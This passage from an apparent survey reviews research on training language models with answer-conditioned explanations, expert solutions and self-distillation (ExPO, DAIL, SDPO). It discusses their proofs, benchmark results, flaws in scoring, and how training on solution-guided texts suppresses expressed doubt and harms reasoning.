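One problem is to compute 9!/8!, where 9! means 9 × 8 × … × 1. The expert writes out both products and gives the answer, 9, in one line. The model's explanation defines the factorial, rewrites 9! as 9 × 8!, and cancels 8!.

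### Why knowing the answer should help

To produce an explanation, Zhou and colleagues put the question and the correct answer in the prompt and sample the reasoning:

*c̃* ~ π(*c* | *q*, *a*)

They prove that, on average, reasoning drawn from this distribution is at least as likely to lead to the right answer as the model's ordinary reasoning. To follow the proof, write *s*(*c*) for π(*a* | *q*, *c*), the chance that reasoning *c* leads to the right answer. The average of *s* over the model's ordinary reasoning is *J*. By Bayes' rule,

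π(*c* | *q*, *a*) = π(*c* | *q*) × *s*(*c*) / *J*

Knowing the answer therefore makes a piece of reasoning more probable if it leads to that answer more often than average, and less probable if it does so less often. The average of *s* over the explanations is

Σ π(*c* | *q*, *a*) × *s*(*c*) = Σ π(*c* | *q*) × *s*(*c*)² / *J*

Before division by *J*, the sum on the right is the average of *s*² over ordinary reasoning. Jensen's inequality implies that the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so this sum is at least *J*². Dividing by *J* shows that the explanations lead to the right answer with an average probability of at least *J*.

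*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result and shows that the gain is exactly the variance of *s* divided by *J*. Suppose 10% of a model's reasoning leads to the right answer half the time, and the other 90% does so 1% of the time. The model's success rate is 5.9%, but reasoning drawn according to Bayes' rule would succeed 42.5% of the time. If all the reasoning were equally likely to succeed, the variance would be zero and knowing the answer wouldn't help.

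Reasoning can lead to the right answer without being sound. For example, a text that only states the answer would have an *s* close to 1. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves a version of the result for a broader measure of a text's quality, but only if better texts don't tend to be less likely to lead to the right answer.

A known answer is also less useful for selecting sound reasoning when it is easy to guess. Suppose 5% of a model's explanations are sound, and these always reach the right answer. If unsound explanations reach a particular number only once in 1,000 times, about 98% of the explanations that reach the right answer will be sound. On a yes-or-no question where unsound explanations are right half the time, fewer than 10% will be.

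The proof also doesn't depend on *a* being correct, so if the answer key has a mistake, explanations of the mistaken answer will, on average, make that answer at least as probable as before.

We must also assume that a model given the answer in its prompt samples from the distribution in Bayes' rule. One can sample from that distribution directly by having the model try the question repeatedly and keeping the attempts that end in *a*. That isn't practical for a problem the model almost never solves, so researchers put the answer in the prompt instead. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) argues that a well-trained model approximates the right distribution, but acknowledges a mismatch because the answer comes before the reasoning in the prompt and after it in the formula. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns that reasoning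 written with the answer in view can depend on information the model won't have later. The lemma therefore doesn't guarantee that explanations written this way are better.

Lin and colleagues checked this on 50 hard questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight attempts. Given the answers, the model wrote acceptable reasoning for more than half of the questions. GPT-5 judged reasoning acceptable if it was coherent and showed no sign of relying on the given answer. The result is encouraging, although the judge was a model and nearly half the questions still lacked acceptable reasoning.

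### Adding the explanations to training

Zhou and colleagues tested explanations in two kinds of training. The preference-based version uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. The explanation with the correct answer is the preferred text, and the model's own unaided attempt is the rejected one. For each text, *r* is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

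−ln σ(β × [ln *r*(preferred) − ln *r*(rejected)])

where β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred text gains more, in proportion, than the rejected one.

The loss depends only on these ratios, so it can be misleading when the preferred text is an expert's solution. If training raises the solution's probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million, the ratio is 100 and the loss falls, but the model will still almost never write the solution. In practice, Zhou and colleagues saw the loss quickly approach zero while accuracy barely improved.

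Explanations written at the start of training can also go out of date as the policy changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested an "offline" version with fixed explanations and an "online" version in which the model regularly wrote new ones. The online version did better.

The reward-based version keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and adds another term to what training maximizes:

0.04 × ln π(*c̃*, *a* | *q*)

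Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own explanation, with a small weight, lets the model learn even when all its attempts fail. A much larger weight of 0.5 reduced accuracy, probably because the explanations contain errors.

Zhou and colleagues give this example. A box holds six cards: three are black on both sides, two are red on both sides, and one is black on one side and red on the other. Someone draws a card at random and sees a red side. What is the chance that the other side is also red? Four of the five red sides belong to cards that are red on both sides, so the answer is 4/5.

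In its unaided attempt, the model counted all five red sides as belonging to those cards and answered 1. In its explanation, it reached 4/5 but also wrote that the cards in the box have six sides in total, when they have twelve, and that the chance of seeing red is therefore 5/6. The mistake didn't affect the final answer. Zhou and colleagues accept that some explanations will be imperfect, and expect the model to correct what it learns from them through its own rewarded attempts.

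### Results on the hardest problems

The competition problems in the MATH test come in five levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-3B solved in at least one of four attempts (pass@4) after each kind of training.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with explanations | 96 | 91 | 86 | 76 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning with expert solutions | 95 | 89 | 83 | 65 | 12 |
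| Reinforcement learning alone | 91 | 84 | 77 | 39 | 2 |

The differences are small on easy problems and large on hard ones, as expected if explanations mainly help where learning would otherwise stall. The original model solved only 9% of the level 5 problems even with 128 attempts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on explanations did more than raise the frequency of solutions the model could already produce.

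However, the scores seem too low. Averaged over all five levels, the original model scores about 56% with 128 attempts. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 65.9% for the same model, which is also more than Zhou and colleagues report after training with expert solutions (61.9%) or reinforcement learning alone (50.3%). Their prompt or scoring probably lowered the model's scores. If so, explanations may have helped partly by teaching it to write answers that the scorer accepted, as worked examples in prompts did in Cheng's experiments. The same problem probably affected all three kinds of training, so their order is more believable than the size of the gaps.

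Qwen models are also an awkward choice for such tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes training methods, some using random rewards, that improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores but not those of other models, and argues that Qwen2.5 may have seen some test problems before. Such exposure can't fully explain the benefit of explanations here, because Llama 3.2-3B also did best with them, scoring 58.9% on MATH, compared with 48.2% with expert solutions and 44.4% with reinforcement learning alone.

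In the preference-based version, Zhou and colleagues claim that explanations consistently did better than expert solutions, but their table has one exception. Llama trained online on MATH scored 53.6% with expert solutions and 50.2% with explanations. In the other seven comparisons, scores were 7 to 11 points higher with explanations.

The researchers tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the advantage was smaller at that size. Adding explanations to reinforcement learning raised scores by 18 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 5 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The benefit of expert solutions also shrank, from 12 points to 2, as expertise reversal would predict. But the researchers trained the larger models with a different method that leaves most parameters unchanged, so the models' greater skill may not be why the gains shrank.

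ExPO's experiments covered only mathematics. Lin and colleagues used a related method to train a model on questions from a wider range of subjects. The model scored 40.9% on a difficult science test, compared with 35.4% when trained with a strong form of reinforcement learning without explanations. This model was small too, at 1.7 billion parameters.

### Hints that depend on the model's progress

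*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that gives the model help only after it fails. The model first tries each problem without help. If every attempt fails, it sees the first part of a reference solution in the next round of training, and it sees more if it keeps failing. When it succeeds, part of the solution is hidden again. The model uses the hint to write its own solution, then trains on that solution without the hint, but only if the solution earned a higher reward than every unaided attempt. This is like the adaptive fading that Kalyuga recommends for people, except that the model starts with no help. Phan and colleagues cite research on fading and Chi's study of self-explanation.

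They tested the method in a simulation where the reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight kinds of hard decision. Reinforcement learning alone solved 99.1% of new easy problems and none of the hard ones. The new method solved 99.5% of the hard ones. A version trained directly on the flawed solutions reached only 12.8%, and a version without the check on hinted solutions did essentially the same. When the model always saw the full solution, including the answer, it learned to copy the answer, and its score fell to about 1% once the solution was removed.

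The method also worked on real mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B, this time without the extra training that produces the "Instruct" version, scored 55.2% on 500 MATH problems with the method and 44.0% with reinforcement learning alone. It scored 39.8% before either, fairly close to the 42.6% that Qwen's developers report for the full test, so this comparison looks more trustworthy than ExPO's. However, the model was given parts of full solutions, and on harder problems an answer alone may be too weak a hint.

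### How closely this resembles self-explanation

Chi's physics students explained complete solutions, but a model trained with ExPO gets only the answer and has to supply all the steps. This makes it more like the children in Siegler's experiment who explained why the experimenter's answer was right.

ExPO's results fit the prediction that models learn more from their own explanations than from supplied ones, but they don't show why. Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit mostly to the explanations being close to the model's policy. Psychologists attribute the benefit in people to the new inferences they make when they explain. The factorial example fits both accounts, because the model's version is in its own style and states a step, 9! = 9 × 8!, that the expert left out.

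Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by training one copy of the model on expert solutions reworded in the model's style, and another on expert solutions with the missing steps added in the expert's terse style. Until someone runs such a test, ExPO is better evidence that the training method works than that people and models learn by the same mechanism.

All these methods also depend on a correct answer from outside the model. STaR uses it to prompt explanations and to filter them, and Phan's method uses it to decide which hinted solutions to keep. A model can learn to solve problems that it can't yet solve, provided that a person or a program can supply the answer. An unsolved problem has no known answer to put in the prompt. Even a correct answer may be of little use when the task is to prove a theorem. For example, telling a model that the Riemann hypothesis is true would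 give it almost nothing to reason back from.

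## Training a model on solutions written by human experts

ExPO's explanations differed from expert solutions in both style and the steps they included. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) mostly varied the style, and also tested whether the solutions had to be correct.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first training set was the 7,500 correct human solutions that come with the MATH problems. For the second and third sets, a stronger model, Gemma-2-27B, tried each problem 64 times. For each problem, the researchers put one attempt with the right final answer in the second set and one with a wrong final answer in the third, where such attempts existed. They did the same for GSM8K and for MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks.

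The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training.

| Model and test | Human solutions | Model-written, right answers | Model-written, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 49 | 43 |
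| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 47 | 45 |

In every row, the model-written solutions worked better than the human ones, even when all their final answers were wrong. But each score is the highest the model reached on the test at any point in training. Averaged over all of training, Llama scored 17% on MATH with human solutions and 15% with wrong answers, which makes that row weak evidence. Gemma's MATH results are stronger evidence. They averaged 16.2%, 22.3% and 18.3% over five repetitions, with margins of error below one point.

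The table leaves out Qwen's results on MATH and GSM8K, where it scored 53% and 69% before any training. No set of solutions changed those scores much, and the human-written solutions did as well as any other set.

### Wrong answers with mostly correct steps

One GSM8K problem describes 24 kilos of sugar divided equally among four bags, one of which tears and loses half its sugar. Gemma-2-27B correctly calculated that each bag held 6 kilos and that the torn one had 3 left. It then counted the three whole bags as 3 kilos each and answered 12 instead of 21. Training on this solution gives a model three correct steps and one mistake. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four had faulty reasoning.

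To see how much error a model can tolerate, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B write solutions that were wrong throughout. One, about the number of lemons in a gallon of lemonade, multiplies by the square root of the number of lemons. Training on these solutions lowered Gemma-2-2B's score on the MATH problems from 12% to 8%. When a quarter of the training texts were nonsense and the rest had right answers, Gemma-2-2B scored 18%, about the same as after training on human solutions.

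These experiments help separate the effect of closeness to the policy from the effect of correctness. At the start of training, the average loss per token was 0.86 for the human solutions and between 0.57 and 0.59 for Gemma's right answers, wrong answers and nonsense. Gemma's three sets were about equally close to the policy, but the models trained on them scored 23%, 19% and 8%. Correct steps therefore matter a great deal when closeness is equal. The human solutions were the most reliable but the furthest from the policy, and the model trained on them scored 17%.

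Correctness mattered even more in Countdown, a puzzle where players combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The three models scored 34–38% after training on right answers and 16–21% after training on wrong ones. Countdown has no human solutions for comparison.

### Rewording the human solutions

Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B rewrite the human MATH solutions in its own words, keeping the same logical steps. Training on the rewritten solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B scored 34% when trained on Gemma-2-27B's own correct solutions.

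The rewording made each token only about 3% more probable on average, but over 200 tokens that makes the whole text about 500 times more probable. This suggests that human solutions are more useful to a model when they are written in a style familiar to it, even with no new steps. Formatting may explain part of the gain, though. In one example in the paper, the reworded solution ends with the "Final Answer" line that the test prompt requires, and the original doesn't.

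The model-written solutions may also have helped because a stronger model wrote them. When Gemma-2-2B trained on its own attempts, it scored 19% with those that had right answers and 15% with those that had wrong ones. Llama scored 23% and 20%. Both models scored higher with their own right answers than with human solutions, but their own wrong answers had no clear advantage. The success of wrong answers therefore seems to depend on a stronger model writing them, which isn't possible when training the best model available.

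Solutions from a capable author don't always help, either. Motif Technologies' *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on reasoning written by one model raised another model's score on a coding test from 51.8% to 63.7%, while training on reasoning from a different, larger model lowered it to 33.9%. The company suspects that the larger model's reasoning was too unlike the learner's. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, had a similar problem when training models to use websites. They addressed this by keeping the recorded actions and having the model being trained write its own reasons for them.

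### People who wrote out their thinking

If human solutions are too terse, people could write down more of their reasoning. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition mathematicians to do this for 50 problems. The first version of their solutions documented their thinking in much more detail than a textbook would. The second added labelled stages, including "But wait..." where an approach failed, and the third added simple special cases.

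For the fourth version, the writers rearranged the steps of their solutions into an order in which someone might have discovered them. People usually write up a solution after finding it, so they may state a conclusion before the steps that led to it. For example, a write-up might state that a triangle is equilateral and then justify this, while a model might derive that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

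None of this worked. After training on the four versions, Qwen2.5-32B solved between 3.9% and 5.5% of 256 competition problems on an average attempt. It solved 19.3% after training on 50 solutions to the same training problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. Training on QwQ solutions with wrong answers worked just as well (21.2%), and removing phrases like "but wait" from QwQ's solutions made little difference (18.7%).

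So adding steps in a human style didn't help here, while Chandra's rewording helped without adding steps. This suggests that a solution's familiarity to the model matters more than how completely it covers the steps. But Du and colleagues acknowledge that 50 solutions by several people are a small and inconsistent sample. QwQ's solutions also reflected its greater skill.

### Expanding a solution the model couldn't find

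The model that wrote the training solutions could solve most of the MATH and GSM8K problems. By contrast, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, started with 903 problems set in the AIME competition between 1985 and 2023 and kept only the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Volunteers had already written solutions to these problems on a website for competition students.

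Training Qwen directly on the human solutions lowered its scores on new problems. STaR's method, which trains the model on explanations it writes when given only the final answer, also lowered them.

Mendes and colleagues blame the first failure partly on skipped steps. In one geometry solution, the author relies on an angle being acute without proving it. Experts also write "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and then give the result. A human reader can do the missing calculation mentally or on paper, but a language model does much of its calculation in the text it writes. A model that imitates such sentences may learn to state results without working them out.

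Imitation may also disrupt reasoning that a model already does well. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions could improve a reasoning model's answers while suppressing its ability to write out valid reasoning.

The remedy, called DAIL, first has the model expand the expert's solution. The model is given the problem and the solution, and is told to solve the problem as if for the first time, deriving every intermediate result and never mentioning the solution it was given. The expanded versions were about four times as long as the originals. The model is then trained to produce such reasoning from the problem alone. This is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to match what it produces when it has extra information.

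This is closer than ExPO to what Chi's physics students did, because the model has a complete solution to explain.

Simple expansion worked less well with Qwen3, a reasoning model, because its texts kept citing the reference solution and contained fewer self-corrections. Mendes and colleagues therefore generated each text with two copies of the model, only one of which could see the solution. The copy without the solution proposes each token, and the token is kept if the copy with the solution gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, the copy with the solution chooses the token. This produced better training texts for Qwen3. The reason isn't obvious, because the copy without the solution can only add tokens that the other copy would very probably have chosen anyway.

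### Penalizing rationalization shortcuts

A model given the solution may also take rationalization shortcuts, steps that reach a known result without deriving it. In one expanded text, the model got a result with an irrational part and ignored that part to reach the expert's answer. Such a step looks like reasoning but is useless on a new problem, where there is no known result to work toward. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model on it as heavily as on a valid step.

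DAIL discourages shortcuts by comparing two frozen copies of the original model. One has the expert's full solution in its prompt. The other has only the solution's final answer, if there is one, and a list of intermediate results. For 17 × 24, these would be 408, 340 and 68. The copy with the full solution would tend to write that 17 × 20 is 340, while the other might go straight to 340 + 68 = 408.

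At each token, training minimizes

*D*(model, full) − 0.1 × *D*(model, fragments)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the model toward the copy with the full solution, and the second pushes it gently away from the copy with the fragments. If *F* and *S* are the probabilities that these two copies give a token, the loss is lowest when the model's own probability for it is proportional to

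(*F* / *S*^0.1)^(1/0.9)

Suppose the next token begins either a derivation or a jump to the result. The copy with the full solution gives the derivation a probability of 0.6, and the copy with the fragments gives it 0.1. The best value for the model is then about 0.67. The penalty is mild, but it applies at every token where the two copies' probabilities differ.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard problems, the untrained model solved 41% in at least one of 128 attempts. Training it to match the copy given the full solution raised this to 44%, and adding the penalty raised it to 46%. Training it to match the copy given the fragments lowered it to about 38%. Most of the gain came from the expert's full solution, and the penalty added two problems.

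### More problems solved, but no better first attempts

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of competition problems. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@128.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | BeyondAIME (100) | AIME 2024–2025 (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8%, 33.5% | 4.1%, 41.0% | 9.8%, 51.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 417 problems | 7.7%, 32.8% | 4.2%, 40.0% | 9.0%, 53.3% |
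| DAIL on the 417 problems | 6.4%, 37.8% | 4.3%, 46.0% | 8.8%, 63.3% |

After training with DAIL, the model could solve more problems when given many attempts, but its average attempt was no better. The tests used an answer key to identify the correct attempts, but a user with a new problem wouldn't have an answer key.

DAIL itself needs no answer key, because the expert's solution provides all the correction during training. Mendes and colleagues could therefore also train on 669 olympiad problems that ask for proofs, which a method that rewards correct final answers can't use. The solutions were by Evan Chen, a coach of the US International Mathematical Olympiad team. After this training, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters solved about as many test problems in 128 attempts as the untrained models did with twice as much reasoning text.

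The method doesn't help every model. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 24% on BeyondAIME with 128 attempts, and its average accuracy per attempt fell slightly, from 0.64% to 0.47%. Mendes and colleagues conclude that the model must be good enough to learn from the material. Leppink's less knowledgeable statistics students faced a similar difficulty when they had to write their own arguments.

DAIL is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning when the model can already solve some of the problems. On small mazes, which the model sometimes solved before training, an average attempt succeeded 20.6% of the time after DAIL and 43.5% after reinforcement learning. But with 128 attempts per maze, the model trained with DAIL solved every maze, while the one trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer than half. On difficult health questions, DAIL did not change the total score.

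### Why knowing the answer was enough for ExPO

Explanations based on the final answer alone did better than expert solutions in most of ExPO's tests, but they made the model worse in DAIL's. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | ExPO | Answer-only explanations in DAIL's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Training problems | School and competition problems of mixed difficulty | 417 competition problems the model had failed 32 times |
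| Training | Preference pairs, or reinforcement learning with a small weight on explanations | Supervised fine-tuning on explanations |
| Main measure | Pass@4 | Pass@k, up to 128 attempts |

The main reason is probably that the problems are so hard. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which reveals little about how to find it. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this limit and wrote that if a model can't reason better even when it knows the answer, the problem is probably too hard for this kind of training. They also note that a model could write its explanation from part of an expert's solution, so DAIL fits their theory, though it contradicts the idea that an answer is always enough.

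But ExPO's hardest problems were also hard for its model. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved only 4% of the level 5 problems in 64 attempts, although faulty scoring may have made that figure too low. The training method could therefore matter too. With reinforcement learning, rewarded attempts can correct what a model learned from a bad explanation, which can't happen when a model is trained only on its explanations.

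Not every kind of hint helps in reinforcement learning, however. Mendes and colleagues also tested NuRL, which gives the model a high-level hint based on the correct answer when its own attempts fail. With 128 attempts, NuRL did worse on all three tests than reinforcement learning without hints.

The measure also affects the comparison. ExPO measured performance at four attempts, where DAIL changed Qwen's scores by only +0.8, +1.7 and −0.4 points. Researchers could find out which difference matters most by training copies of one model on the same problems with both kinds of explanation, with and without reinforcement learning.

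### What experts leave out when they teach

Human learners also have to cope with missing steps. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the decisions it requires. Much of this knowledge is unconscious. In cognitive task analysis, an interviewer takes the expert through a task and asks about the knowledge behind each step. Surgeons who taught with this prompting described 22% more steps on average than surgeons who taught without it, and a meta-analysis of instruction based on the method found a large benefit for learners (*g* = 0.871).

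Experts leave out steps for different reasons. A mathematician who skips the quadratic formula could easily write it out but assumes the reader doesn't need it, while a surgeon may not be able to say what prompted a decision. A model can fill the first kind of gap from general knowledge of mathematics, but to fill the second it has to infer the reason from what the expert did.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this kind of inference with mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and written a three-step guide to how the tutors respond to a child's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, including experts' replies, and had it write its own guide. About 450 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then responded to children's mistakes,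 such as saying that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99, using one of several guides or none.

On a ten-point scale, people without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 points with the guide based on interviews, and about zero with the guide GPT-4o wrote from the conversations. A guide GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations was no better than the one based on interviews, so the experts' behavior contained information that neither the interviews nor the model's general knowledge had supplied.

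The title somewhat overstates what the experiment shows. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and it rated those based on its own guide as clearly more caring than those based on the interview guide, but not clearly more useful. Its guide told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement. Nobody measured whether children learned more, or whether the guide described how the experts think. Still, the result resembles DAIL's in that the model produced something better than the experts' own account, but only when it had the experts' work to start from.

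### What "demonstrations hurt" means here

Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate human demonstrations word for word made it worse, but having it expand them first made it better, at least over many attempts. The information in the demonstrations was still necessary, since explanations written from the answer alone also made the model worse. The harm from imitation came from the form of the demonstrations, and perhaps also from requiring the model to copy every token.

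The harm looks like a clash between human text and the model's policy. It isn't expertise reversal, because Qwen had failed all 417 problems and was a beginner at them. Chandra's results fit expertise reversal a little better. Training on human solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH score from 12% to 17% and made little difference to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which began at 53%. But Qwen2.5-1.5B also gained little from model-written solutions, so it may have had little left to learn from such problems.

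DAIL is also limited by what the experts can solve, because expansion makes an expert's solution easier to learn from, but someone has to find that solution first. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) noted that human-written reasoning in general offers no clear way to solve problems harder than its writers can solve.

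## Models that lose expressed doubt when they explain a known solution

When Mendes and colleagues had Qwen3 expand expert solutions, it wrote fewer self-corrections. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on such texts can seriously harm a model's reasoning even if every text is correct. In its clearest experiment, a model's score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 55% to 20%.

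Suppose, for example, that a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. Working alone, it might write: "There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41. Wait, 12 is on both lists, so I've counted it twice. There are 8 multiples of 12, so the answer is 33." With a correct solution in its prompt, it might write: "There are 25 multiples of 4, 16 multiples of 6 and 8 multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33."

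The second text is tidier, and it contains no rationalization shortcut because every step is valid. But it leaves out how the writer discovered the overlap. Suppose the question changes to numbers divisible by 4, 6 or 10. A model that has learned the second style might add the three counts, subtract the three overlaps and answer 35. The right answer is 36, because 60 is on all three lists and this method adds it three times and subtracts it three times, leaving it out of the total. A model that habitually checks its total is more likely to catch the mistake.

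### Matching a better-informed copy

Kim and colleagues mainly studied on-policy self-distillation. "On-policy" means that the model in training writes the text itself. The informed copy, which has extra information in its prompt as in DAIL, only supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training minimizes

*L* = Σ *D*(π(· | *q*, *y*), π(· | *q*, *h*, *y*))

where *q* is the question, *h* is the extra information, *y* is the text so far and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum covers every token the model writes. Only the first set of probabilities changes in response to the loss.

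Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 at some point, while the informed copy, which has been given the solution, gives it 0.02. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, this position adds about 0.58 to the loss, while a position where the two copies agree adds nothing. Training therefore makes "Wait" rarer, whether or not the doubt was justified. For the doubt words that Kim and colleagues measured, the divergence was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average, and largest for "Hmm".

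*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. The model in training reasonably wrote "But wait", but a larger model that could see the solution gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability that the first model did.

### Four amounts of information

Kim and colleagues chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model then answered them with different amounts of information in its prompt. The researchers counted the uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe", "actually" and "check", in its responses. The last column of the table gives the average number of these words divided by the average response length.

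| Information in the prompt | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Also a correct solution, without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Also an answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Also the full solution, with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

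When the model could see the full solution, its answers were 86% shorter and had 95% fewer doubt words, so doubt was also less frequent relative to length. Asking the model to include as much uncertainty as possible raised the number of doubt words only from 8.8 to 31.4.

### Training on 800 correct texts

The researchers then trained the same model by supervised fine-tuning on 800 of its own correct answers. One set came from the problem-only prompt and the other from the prompt with the full solution. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on four mathematics tests after this training.

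| Training texts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the full solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of expressed doubt. But the guided texts were also about six times shorter, so the model may simply have learned to stop too early.

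A companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), removed the doubt without showing the model a solution. The researchers told several models to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 correct answers from each model and trained it on them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the same 7-billion-parameter model fell from 50% to 30%, a loss of 6 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter version fell from 80% to 43%, a loss of 11. The harm evidently doesn't require a known solution, though the instruction probably shortened the answers too.

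The most direct test used ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally gives every token in an attempt the same score. Kim and colleagues changed the score of each doubt word to −0.5 or lower, even in correct attempts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that discouraging doubt words does some harm, but the penalty also applied to harmless uses of words like "check" and, like self-distillation, shortened the answers.

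But length can't be the whole explanation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models a shorter output limit during training. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points while answers grew 17.9% longer.

### Longer runs with and without the solution

Kim and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation, on 14,000 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with the full solution cut the score by about two-fifths. Removing the chain of thought from the solution made the drop smaller, but the model still scored lower than before training. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 46% of its score, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 12%.

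As a control, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to match the larger Qwen3-8B on the smaller model's own attempts. This raised its average score on three competitions from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the larger model could also see the solution, the score fell to 35.0% instead. The training was otherwise the same, so seeing the solution made the larger model a worse teacher.

In the self-distillation runs, all five reasoning models lost accuracy, between 0.8 and 6.4 points. The informed copies wrote short answers and still did well on the same problems, because they could rely on the solution. The trained models also wrote shorter answers but no longer had the solution to rely on. They lost less accuracy when the copy saw only the final answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that, in general, extra information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

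This may help explain why ExPO's explanations improved its models. ExPO gave its models only the answer, and they weren't reasoning models that relied on long stretches of self-correction. In the companion study, standard models corrected themselves in under 1% of their answers, so they had much less self-correction to lose.

### Why the method worked in chemistry

SDPO's developers had reported that it improved chemistry scores faster than reinforcement learning while making answers shorter. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2,400 chemistry questions fall into only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. The test questions came from the same collection, and a model that has seen hundreds of examples of each type gains little from exploring.

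They tested this idea by varying the number of mathematics problems used in training. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind reinforcement learning. On new competition problems, the models trained on the fewest problems did worst.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, later found that SDPO's chemistry gains came with losses in other areas. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for reinforcement learning. But the model's average score in biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points after SDPO, while reinforcement learning raised it by 1.6. The chemistry questions were multiple-choice, so they may have needed less reasoning than competition mathematics. SDPO's gains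 in programming didn't carry over to new problems, on which all three models tested did worse after SDPO and better after reinforcement learning.

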